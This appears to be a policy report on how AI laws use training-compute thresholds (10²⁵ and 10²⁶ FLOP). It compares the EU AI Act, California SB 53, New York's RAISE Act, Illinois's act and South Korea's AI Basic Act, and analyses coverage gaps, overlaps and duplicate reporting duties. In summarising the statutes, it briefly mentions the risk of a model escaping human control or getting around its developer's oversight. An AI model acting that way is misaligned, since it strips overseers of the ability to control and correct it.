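# Coverage gaps and overlaps among regimes governing frontier AI training compute

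## Training compute, regimes and what it means to be covered

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to produce an AI model. Since 2023 lawmakers have used it to decide which AI developers must file reports, run safety tests and adopt security measures. A developer has these duties if its model took more than a set number of operations, and lighter duties or none if it took fewer. The European Union's AI Act sets this threshold at 10²⁵ operations (a one followed by 25 zeros), and a US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, set one at 10²⁶. Laws and proposals elsewhere use other thresholds, apply to other territories and companies, and count operations differently. As a result, the developer of one large model can have to file similar reports with two authorities, while the developer of another model of about the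 same size has no duties under any of these laws. To find out how often this happens, we need a measure of a model's size and a definition of what it means for a set of laws to cover it.

### What training compute measures

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. During training, a computer feeds data through the model and adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the model's errors. Nearly all of this work is arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point, and one such operation is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A training run is the computation that produces a model or trains an existing one further, though laws differ on where one run ends and the next begins.

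Compute in this sense is a total number of operations (FLOP), which is easy to confuse with speed, or operations per second (FLOP/s). Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip that performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at that rate. The law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. A small cluster running for a year can perform as many operations as a large one running for a month, and a law with a threshold in FLOP treats the two alike.

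Developers can estimate the total from two facts about the model. For a dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, the usual approximation is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text, with repeats counted each time. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the methods behind a public database of models, explains the six. When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The computer then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, and this takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Two plus four is six operations per parameter per token.

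Meta's largest Llama 3 model makes a good test, because Meta published both inputs and its own figure for the result. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model is dense, has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. So

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which matches the 3.8 × 10²⁵ that Meta states. A run of this size is well above the European line and well below 10²⁶.

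The other common method estimates compute from the hardware. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on the AI Act's duties for model providers, uses the formula C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they run, H is the peak speed of each chip, and U is the fraction of that peak achieved in practice. Epoch AI puts U at 30 to 50 per cent for large runs. If 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips each ran at 40 per cent of their peak of 989 trillion operations per second, they would take about 111 days to reach the Llama figure. The Commission accepts either method if, in the provider's best judgement, the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent.

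The six-times formula is still in ordinary use. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies it to a table of recent models. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only the active parameters. Outsiders who lack the inputs can make only much rougher estimates. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 rests on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time, and belongs to a class of estimates that the group trusts only to within a factor of about 31 either way. People also disagree about whether a developer should include data generated by another model or later fine-tuning in the total, and the choice can move a model across a threshold.

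### Why lawmakers chose it

In 2024, Heim and Koessler made the fullest case for using training compute as the measure, based partly on timing. A large run can occupy tens of thousands of chips, so the developer has to work out the compute in advance to book and budget for them. A regulator can then ask for notice, or for protection of the model against theft, before the model exists. Tests of what a model can do are closer to what lawmakers worry about, but they come after the money is spent. They also follow no common standard, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out, and they can show that a model has a dangerous ability far more easily than that it lacks one.

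Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million and 10²⁶ about $70 million. These figures are low because they cover only chip rental for the final run, at an hourly rate that Heim and Koessler call optimistic. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million to develop, and it puts the model's training compute at about a fifth of 10²⁶ FLOP. The higher development cost strengthens the argument, if anything, since a developer that can afford it can probably also afford to file a report. But the protection for smaller developers weakens over time, because the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years for machine learning chips, according to an estimate Heim and Koessler cite,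 and this brings a fixed threshold within their reach.

The most important part of the case is that compute had tracked capability, though Heim and Koessler think this may also be the most contested part. Researchers had found that a model's prediction error falls as its training compute rises, in regular patterns known as scaling laws. Lower error tended to go with greater ability at practical tasks, and greater ability with greater potential for harm. Each of these relationships is loose, and the overall relationship between compute and harm is looser still, so Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. The link between compute and capability has since weakened. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that compute tracks progress at the frontier less accurately than outsiders expected and that much of the recent gain came from better algorithms, according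 to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*.

Because the proxy is crude, Heim and Koessler wanted a compute threshold to serve only as an initial filter. It would identify models that deserve a closer look, and evaluations would then determine what their developers must do. EU law already takes this approach with online platforms. A service with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union must assess the systemic risks it creates.

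Some also hoped that outsiders could check the figures. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, observed that data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to trace, whereas large-scale training needs a lot of electricity and thousands of specialised chips from a supply chain that a few companies dominate. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour and could confirm a customer's total without seeing the model. Governments have so far made little use of these opportunities for checking. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that every jurisdiction it examined relies on the developer's own figure and has no independent technical means of checking it.

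### Coverage, gaps and multiplicity

In this report, a regime is any law, rule or agreement that attaches duties to some set of training runs, models or developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes the design problem as determining which entities must comply with which obligations, and thresholds are the standard tool for this. A regime's coverage threshold is the size above which it applies, whether measured in compute, revenue, cost or capability. A regime usually also requires a jurisdictional link, such as the place of training, the home of the developer or the market where the developer offers the model, and it may exempt some runs. It covers a run only if the threshold is exceeded, any required link exists and no exemption applies.

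Let U be the set of runs that policymakers want covered. Let C₁, C₂ and so on be the sets of runs that the first regime, the second regime and the rest actually reach. The gap is then

U ∖ (C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ …),

that is, every run in U that belongs to none of the C's. The multiplicity of a run is the number of C's that contain it. A run in U with multiplicity zero lies in the gap, and a run with multiplicity two or more is an overlap.

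The C's are in principle matters of fact that a lawyer with good data and enough time could work out, but U is a policy choice. Someone who worries about catastrophic misuse will draw it differently from someone who worries about market power, and both have to choose a cutoff on a continuous range of risk. Anyone who says a run "falls through the gap" is therefore assuming a view about which runs ought to be covered, so two people can agree on every legal detail and still disagree about the size of the gap.

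Suppose U contains four runs, of 2, 8, 30 and 100 units, where one unit is 10²⁵ FLOP. Regime A has a threshold of one unit but applies only to developers in its own territory, who carried out the first and third runs. Regime B applies to developers everywhere but has a threshold of ten units, so it covers the third and fourth runs.

| Run | Compute (units of 10²⁵ FLOP) | Regime A | Regime B | Multiplicity |
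|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | reaches | – | 1 |
| Second | 8 | – | – | 0 |
| Third | 30 | reaches | reaches | 2 |
| Fourth | 100 | – | reaches | 1 |
| Total compute | 140 | 32 | 130 | |

Together, the two regimes cover three of the four runs and 132 of the 140 units of compute. The second run is not covered because it is too small for B and outside the area A covers. It is a quarter of the runs but less than 6 per cent of the compute. The count of runs matters more if each run over the line carries its own risk, while the share of compute matters more if the concern is with the bulk of the world's computation.

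Now suppose that each authority publishes only its totals. A reports 32 units and B reports 130, which add up to 162. That exceeds the 140 units performed because both reports include the 30 units of the third run. Subtracting those units once gives the correct covered total of 132. The run counts are also misleading. Each authority reports two runs, and the sum matches the four that took place only because one run is counted twice and another is not counted at all. Detecting this requires matching the runs in one register with those in the other, as well as some independent knowledge of which runs took place, since a run in the gap appears in no register.

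The example also shows that some ways of closing a gap create more overlap than others. If B lowers its threshold to five units, it covers the second run and nothing else changes. If A instead extends its rules to developers everywhere, it covers both the second run and the fourth, and the compute under both regimes rises from 30 units to 130.

### Overlap, double counting and duplicate duties

The third run in the example is an overlap, which is not necessarily harmful. Regime A might require the developer to secure the model against theft while regime B requires it to report accidents, and each duty does some good. A duty is duplicated only when both regimes require the same act for the same run, such as two reports with the same contents on different forms. Because many overlaps involve no duplicate duty, counting overlaps will overstate the waste.

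Double counting is the error of including the same computation in a total, or counting it against a limit, more than once. Overlap between regimes can cause it, as in the figure of 162, but it can also arise within a single regime. The European Commission tells providers who start from an existing model's parameters to include the compute that went into those parameters. If two developers each add one unit of training to a base model of 30 units, the three models count as 30, 31 and 31 units. That makes 92 in all, although the chips performed only 32 units of work. Epoch AI's database likewise includes the base model's compute in the totals for models built on it. This is the right way to assess a single model, since the new model inherits what the old one learned, and it leads to double counting only when someone adds the models' totals together.

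### Triggers and caps

How much double counting matters depends on how a regime uses the compute figure. Under today's compute thresholds, a developer who exceeds the threshold takes on duties but may continue training. *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveys the existing threshold regimes, found that all of them trigger obligations based on training compute and none based on inference, the computation used to run a finished model.

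Some proposals would go further and forbid runs above a certain size. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI and separates "strict" thresholds, above which the activity is prohibited, from "regulated" ones, above which it needs a licence or monitoring. Four of the eight give figures, with strict limits on training compute ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and three of those four add a lower, regulated threshold. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would require registration of runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and ban those above 10²⁷. Limits could also be temporary and based on measures other than compute. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, under which AI companies would adopt common limits based partly on prediction error, and would not cross each limit until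 they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

A ceiling of this kind still applies to one run at a time. A cap on total compute instead limits the sum over all runs or all users, so what one developer uses is no longer available to the others. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes such a scheme, with tradable allowances under an annual limit, but only for consumer inference, arguing that a blanket cap on computation would damage research.

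Under a trigger, a mistake about one run does not alter anyone else's obligations. In the four-run example, the developer of the third run may fill in an unnecessary form, and the second run goes unexamined. Now suppose the governments behind A and B had agreed to hold the four runs to a joint total of 150 units. The true total of 140 complies, but adding the two registers gives 162, an apparent breach, and the governments might order unnecessary cuts. If they correct for the overlap, they get 132 and conclude that 18 units remain, although the uncovered run has already used 8 of them.

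## Size thresholds and covered developers in the laws now in force

Five enacted laws attach duties to AI models according to training compute, but none limits how much compute a developer may use. The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and South Korea's AI Basic Act already apply. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's main threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, and the other four laws use 10²⁶.

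| Law | Size threshold | Covered person | Main duties | Date of effect | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP (indicative) | Provider of the model | Technical documentation, information for firms that build on the model, copyright policy, public summary of training data | 2 August 2025 | Applies |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Above 10²⁵ FLOP (rebuttable), or designation by the Commission | Provider of the model | The duties above, plus notice to the Commission, testing, reduction of systemic risks, incident reports and security | 2 August 2025 | Applies |
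| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations | Frontier developer, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | All: release reports, incident reports within 15 days. Large: published safety framework, risk summaries to the state | 1 January 2026 | Applies |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ operations | As in California | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours. Large developers also file a disclosure statement and share the office's costs | 1 January 2027 | Enacted and amended, not yet in effect |
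| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Above 10²⁶ operations | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers | 1 January 2027 (framework and audits 2028) | Enacted, not yet in effect |
| South Korea AI Basic Act and decree | At least 10²⁶ FLOP, plus further criteria | AI business operator | Risk management over the system's life, user protection, reports to the ministry | 22 January 2026 | Applies |

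### The European Union's two levels

The AI Act places its basic duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model, which is roughly a model that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Act sets no numerical threshold for this, but the European Commission's guidelines give a rule of thumb that a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP solely to transcribe speech, which exceeds the compute figure but falls outside the definition because it can do only one thing.

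The EU AI Act's heavier duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which Article 51 defines as those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has such capabilities. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that it will.

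A provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission, by arguing that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument. It can also designate a model below 10²⁵ as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, based on criteria that include the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission may also change the 10²⁵ threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament and the member states can block. Of the five laws, this is the closest to the initial filter that Heim and Koessler wanted.

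### One definition in three states

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's plain-text copy of the California statute, defines a frontier model in almost the same words as the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three define it as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". A foundation model is one trained on broad data, general in its output and adaptable to many tasks. A person who trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a frontier developer.

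SB 53 places a few fairly light duties on every frontier developer in California. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a short report with the release date, supported languages, intended uses and similar facts. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from human control.

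A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, decide whether to release a model and protect unreleased model weights (the parameters) from theft. Their release reports must summarise their risk assessments, and every three months they normally send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

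This second test depends on the company's revenue, not on the training run. A start-up that raises $3 billion from investors and spends it on a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but has little revenue, is a frontier developer but not a large one. A car maker that trained the same model would be a large frontier developer from the start. So would the start-up if the car maker controlled it, because affiliates' revenue counts.

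Penalties also depend on the developer's size. Under New York's RAISE Act, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but only from a large frontier developer. Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents and describe their models, but the act provides no civil penalty if they fail to. The engrossed bill of the Illinois General Assembly sets the same maximum penalties and also limits them to large frontier developers. In California the limit is $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

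Both earlier state laws could have reached further. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53's sponsors narrowed the bill before it passed. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold, and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030. They also removed the attorney general's power to change who the law covers. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend updated definitions each year, beginning by 1 January 2027, and only the Legislature can adopt them.

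New York narrowed its law after enacting it. The original RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. According to JD Supra, it also covered distilled models, which learn to imitate a larger model by training on its outputs, if the compute cost more than $5 million. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler used, $5 million buys about 0.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so this clause could have covered models below the European threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul had signed the original on condition that the legislature amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended law has no distillation clause. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments also replaced the spending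 test with the revenue test and cut maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level.

### South Korea's additional criteria

South Korea's AI Basic Act has three regulatory tracks, one of which covers the safety of frontier models, according to the lawyer Andrew Eichen. The law firm Cooley (2026) reports that the size threshold in the accompanying decree is at least 10²⁶ FLOP of cumulative training compute. Under the draft decree, as summarised by Chambers, a system must also meet criteria that the government publishes separately. The US International Trade Administration lists two criteria alongside compute: use of state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad effect on fundamental rights.

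The European Commission can use its list of criteria to bring in a smaller model, whereas the Korean criteria can only exclude a model. A system trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP using outdated methods might therefore have no safety duties in Korea, while one trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP using the newest methods certainly has none.

The Korean Act may, however, cover more kinds of company. The US state laws place duties on whoever trains the model. The Korean Act regulates AI business operators, which, according to the law firm Shin & Kim, include both developers and companies that offer products using someone else's AI. A single model could in principle bring several Korean businesses under the Act.

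The EU's AI Act regulates uses such as recruitment and also has the 10²⁵ compute threshold for models. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* is therefore only half right when it describes the EU as regulating by use and presents the compute threshold as what separates Korea from the EU.

### Where the 10²⁶ threshold came from

The figure of 10²⁶ entered US policy with President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the Illinois threshold to that order. The order directed the Commerce Department to make companies report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, including how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold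 was 10²³, because a fairly small specialised model might help someone design a pathogen. Both figures applied only until the department set its own.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. It would have put duties on cloud providers and auditors as well as developers. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), one objection to the bill was that a fixed threshold would miss smaller models that reached worrying capabilities through more efficient training.

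President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025. A week earlier, the Biden administration had issued the AI Diffusion Framework, an export-control rule that dealt mainly with chips but also required companies, with some exceptions, to obtain a licence before exporting the weights of a closed model (one whose weights are not public) trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. In May, two days before companies were due to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework.

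The EU's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. For a little over six months before that, none of the regimes described here required anything of developers based on their training compute. In the United States, this gap lasted until 1 January 2026, when SB 53 took effect, according to KPMG.

The laws now in force do not restore the executive order's lower threshold for biological models. A protein model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP was ten times over that threshold in 2024, but is a hundred times below the thresholds in the three states and Korea. It probably does not count as general-purpose in the EU either, because it produces only protein sequences. Training it with more compute would not necessarily bring it under the state laws, which also require a frontier model to be general in its output. For those concerned mainly with engineered pathogens, this gap is larger than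 any in the debate about 10²⁵ and 10²⁶.

Federal officials have since shifted from general thresholds to dealing with particular companies and models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a voluntary scheme for showing models to the government before release and a June 2026 export-control directive aimed at two named Anthropic models. The administration has also opposed the state laws, and a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge them in court. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation but dropped it. Several federal bills are pending, and the three state laws remain in force.

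### What the second and third state laws add

Suppose a developer with large revenues offers a general-purpose model of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in all five territories, and the model meets South Korea's additional criteria. At the end of 2025, only the EU regime covered this model. California's and South Korea's regimes began to cover it in early 2026, and New York's and Illinois's will follow on 1 January 2027, for a total of five. A model of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP offered in the same places remains covered only by the EU regime.

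The New York and Illinois laws therefore mostly apply to runs that California already covers, and they barely narrow the gap. They would add a run only if it exceeded 10²⁶ operations and had a link to New York or Illinois but none to California. Such runs are probably rare. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that frontier developers will offer their models nationwide, and concludes that the three states have in effect set a national standard.

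The states seem to have intended this. Dunne (2026) sees the laws as a coordinated set in which California required transparency, New York added a dedicated office with incident reporting, and Illinois added audits. OpenAI has endorsed the approach under the name "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

The later laws add duties. From 2027 a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement naming its owners and contact people, and it must pay a share of the new office's costs. Illinois requires a similar statement, but developers must renew it every year instead of every two years as in New York. From 2028 Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor annually. The auditor may have no financial interest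 in the developer, gets access to unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's transparency section. The developer must then publish a redacted copy of the report. Of these additions, only the audit could change what outsiders know, because California and New York leave developers to describe their own compliance.

Lawyers and analysts disagree about whether the state laws form a patchwork. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, count the Illinois Act as part of an emerging patchwork of state AI laws, while the Carnegie Endowment (2026) holds that the RAISE Act avoids one by harmonising with California's rules. Each description fits part of the texts. All three laws list the same ten topics for a safety framework and require the developer to publish it on its own website, so a developer can probably meet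 all three duties with one document.

Reports to officials are harder to combine. Suppose that at noon on 1 March 2027 a developer has good reason to believe that someone has stolen its frontier model's weights and that a person has been hurt as a result. The developer must report to New York's office, the Illinois emergency management agency and the Illinois attorney general by noon on 4 March, and to California by 16 March. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states' laws require it to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. All four reports must give nearly the same facts: the date, a short description, and why the event qualifies.

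This is a duplicate duty in the strict sense, and the statutes do little to relieve it. Under each of them, a developer can comply with a federal incident-reporting rule instead, if the rule is at least as strict and a state agency has designated it. None accepts a report filed in another state. New York and Illinois also specify that their duties add to those under other laws. Illinois does reserve the regulation of frontier models to the state, so Chicago cannot add its own regime.

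State and EU requirements duplicate each other less, because the EU's cover a wider range of harms. The US laws all cover only mass casualties and very large losses from a few causes. The EU, as CSIS notes, also requires developers to assess societal risks such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. A developer can reuse its work on biological weapons for both, but needs its assessment of manipulation only for the EU.

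In *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. His argument supports the kind of duty the states chose, but it doesn't justify three sets of reports about the same runs. The better argument for that overlap is that one state's law may be struck down in court or go unenforced while the others remain. The more alike the laws are, the less protection the overlap gives. A ruling that struck down SB 53 because of its definition of a frontier model would also threaten the other two laws.

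### Runs between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶

Of the five laws, only the EU's systemic-risk rules impose special safety duties on general-purpose models trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. Meta's largest Llama 3 model falls well inside this range, and some very capable newer models fall within it too. According to IT之家's report on Anthropic's training figures, the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ operations.

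Anthropic and companies like it may still be frontier developers under state law because of some other, larger model. However, most of the state duties apply only to the developer's frontier models. Suppose a company trains one model with 20 × 10²⁵ FLOP and three with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP each. California requires a release report for the first model but not for the other three, even if one of them is the most capable. Its law covers one of the four runs and 57 per cent of the company's compute. EU law covers all four runs if the company offers the models in the EU.

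California's legislators knew that SB 53 left some models out. They accept in its opening findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that further legislation may then be needed. California and Illinois both encourage, but do not require, developers to report incidents with smaller foundation models.

Coverage in this band therefore depends largely on the European Commission. If the Commission raised its threshold to 10²⁶, which it could do by delegated act, the presumption would end for every model in the band. Only models it then chose to designate would still have the heavier duties, and no other regime would cover the others. A developer can also leave a single model uncovered by not offering it in the EU. Above 10²⁶, if any one regime were withdrawn, three or four others would usually still apply.

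### From the text to actual coverage

A law's text shows which developers it is meant to cover, but whether it covers any depends on which training runs have taken place. When the Korean government presented its decree in September 2025, no model in Korea or abroad met the 10²⁶ standard, according to the Asia Business Daily, though the government expected such models to appear later. The decree's most detailed duties would therefore have produced no reports at that point.

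A more lasting weakness of the state laws is that none of the three requires a developer to publish or file the compute figure that determines whether it is covered. The release report covers languages and intended uses, and the disclosure statements cover owners and addresses. New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large developers that have filed, but the lists will name companies, not models. A company that estimated its largest run at 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP and filed nothing would not appear on them.

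European providers, by contrast, must send the Commission information showing that they have crossed the 10²⁵ threshold when they do so. Their technical documentation, which the Commission can request, must also include the computation used in training. New York could move partway towards this without new legislation, because its office decides what the disclosure statement must contain and could ask for the compute used to train each model. But only large developers that already accept that they have a frontier model must file the statement, so it would not expose a company that wrongly placed itself below the threshold.

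## Place, timing and exemptions, tested on six training runs

A law may not apply to a training run even if the run is far above every threshold. The law may have no territorial connection to the run, its duties may not have begun, or an exemption may apply. The five laws differ more on these points than on size.

### Jurisdictional links

A legislature can tie its rules to where the chips run, where the developer is established or does business, or the market where the developer offers the model. Rules tied to the chips are the easiest to avoid, because a developer can rent chips in another country for its next run. Moving the company is harder, and a developer can escape rules tied to the market only by giving up the customers there. But rules tied to the market also let every jurisdiction where the model is on sale regulate the same run. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) describes a general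 form of this problem, in which governments and companies must trade off regulatory arbitrage (companies seeking out lenient rules) against fragmentation (companies facing many different sets of rules).

Article 2 of the EU AI Act applies the model rules to providers that place a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever they are established. The Act therefore covers a US company that trains in Texas and sells access in Germany, but not a French company that trains in Paris and offers and uses the model only in Brazil. South Korea's Act similarly extends to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea.

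The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Doing part of a training run in a data centre near Buffalo would bring a model under the Act, and so would having one customer in Albany. The Illinois General Assembly's bill uses similar words, but only for the duty to file a disclosure statement. Its duties to publish release reports and report incidents have no territorial clause. California's SB 53 has no territorial clause for any of its duties. In AGORA's copy, it applies to anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model.

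Lawyers interpret this silence differently. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* concludes that SB 53 may apply outside California. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) goes further and treats all three state laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. Clark Hill, another law firm, writes only that the Illinois Act may apply to out-of-state developers if they develop, deploy or operate frontier models in Illinois.

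The broad reading carries a constitutional risk, because under the dormant Commerce Clause US courts can strike down state laws that discriminate against trade between states or burden it too heavily. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that New York's scope clause could help protect its law from such a challenge. California's SB 53 has no such clause, but it may not need one. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that set conditions on pork from animals raised in other states. The dispute matters mainly for a developer with no chips, offices or users in California, because SB 53 would cover it if courts took the law's words literally. A developer that offers its model nationwide has a link to California on any reading.

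### When the duties begin

In one hypothetical case, a large developer plans a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days at a steady rate. The run passes 10²⁵ FLOP on day 3 and 10²⁶ on day 30. The company's staff then use the finished model for three months before its release on day 180.

A large developer needs a disclosure statement before it trains in New York or Illinois. California's rules and the rest of New York's begin to apply on the first day of training, because both statutes include a person who has started a run and "intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. The Illinois bill omits the words about intention. It covers a person who "initiates the training of" a frontier model, but defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer could therefore argue that it has no frontier model until day 30. A court might well reject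 this argument, because it would leave "initiates" with almost no purpose.

In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that its model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, and a developer that has booked the chips for this run knows that before training starts. Article 55 and its code of practice also require the provider to assess systemic risks throughout the model's life, including before release. These duties assume that the company will place the model on the EU market. If it drops that plan on day 100, it may turn out never to have been a provider under the Act. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) separates these early duties for models that later reach the market from the harder question of models that a company uses only internally.

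The public duties in the state laws apply when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A restricted release can therefore count as deployment. Anthropic limited access to its Claude Mythos model to vetted partners, according to Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary. If a model released this way took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and the partners were using it for their own work, the developer would owe a release report.

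The laws' start dates also leave some runs uncovered for a time. Providers that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Illinois bill sets a start date of 1 January 2028 only for the safety framework and the audit, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini expects most provisions to take effect a year earlier. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* differs from the bill in giving the 2028 date for release and incident reports.

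### Internal use

Companies often use their best models internally before releasing them. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release, and the evaluation group METR estimated in 2026 that companies' internal models were about two months ahead of public ones. A company might also decide never to release a model.

The three state laws deal with internal use directly. A large developer's safety framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Frontier developers of any size must report critical incidents even if the model is not public. The regular summaries for state officials are a weaker safeguard, because they have to cover only "any assessment" the developer has made of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that makes few assessments has little to send. California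 also lets the developer replace the three-month schedule with another reasonable one it chooses, while New York and Illinois require the agency's agreement.

The position under the AI Act is much less clear. The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which combines a model with an interface, tools and other software. A company can bring a system under the Act by "putting it into service", which includes supplying it for the company's own use in the Union. But the duties above 10²⁵ FLOP apply to models, and Article 2 covers a model's provider only when the provider places the model on the market. On a quick reading, this leaves out a model that only the company's staff use.

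Pistillo offers two main arguments against that reading. One relies on a broad meaning of "placing on the market". The Act's definition covers the first time a company supplies a model on the EU market as part of its commercial activity, whether for distribution or use, even if it charges nothing. The EU regulation on products linked to deforestation counts use in a trader's own business as commercial activity. If the same holds here, a company places a model on the market when it gives the model to its own staff in the EU. Pistillo admits that this would remove most of the difference between "placing on the market" and "putting into service", which makes it hard to explain why the Act uses both terms.

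The other argument, which Pistillo finds more persuasive, rests on recital 97. (Recitals introduce an EU law and help to interpret it, but cannot override its articles.) Under this recital, if a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. Staff can hardly use a frontier model to write code or run experiments without an interface and access to computers, so almost all serious internal use involves a system. On this argument, once the company supplies that system to its staff in the EU, the model counts as placed on the market and the systemic-risk duties apply.

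The best reply is that the same recital excludes a company's use of its own model for purely internal processes, as long as these are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this exclusion only in a footnote, but much of the dispute depends on it. The exclusion would cover a model that summarises meetings for staff. It is harder to argue that a model is inessential to a company's products if it writes the code for a commercial chatbot or helps to train the next one.

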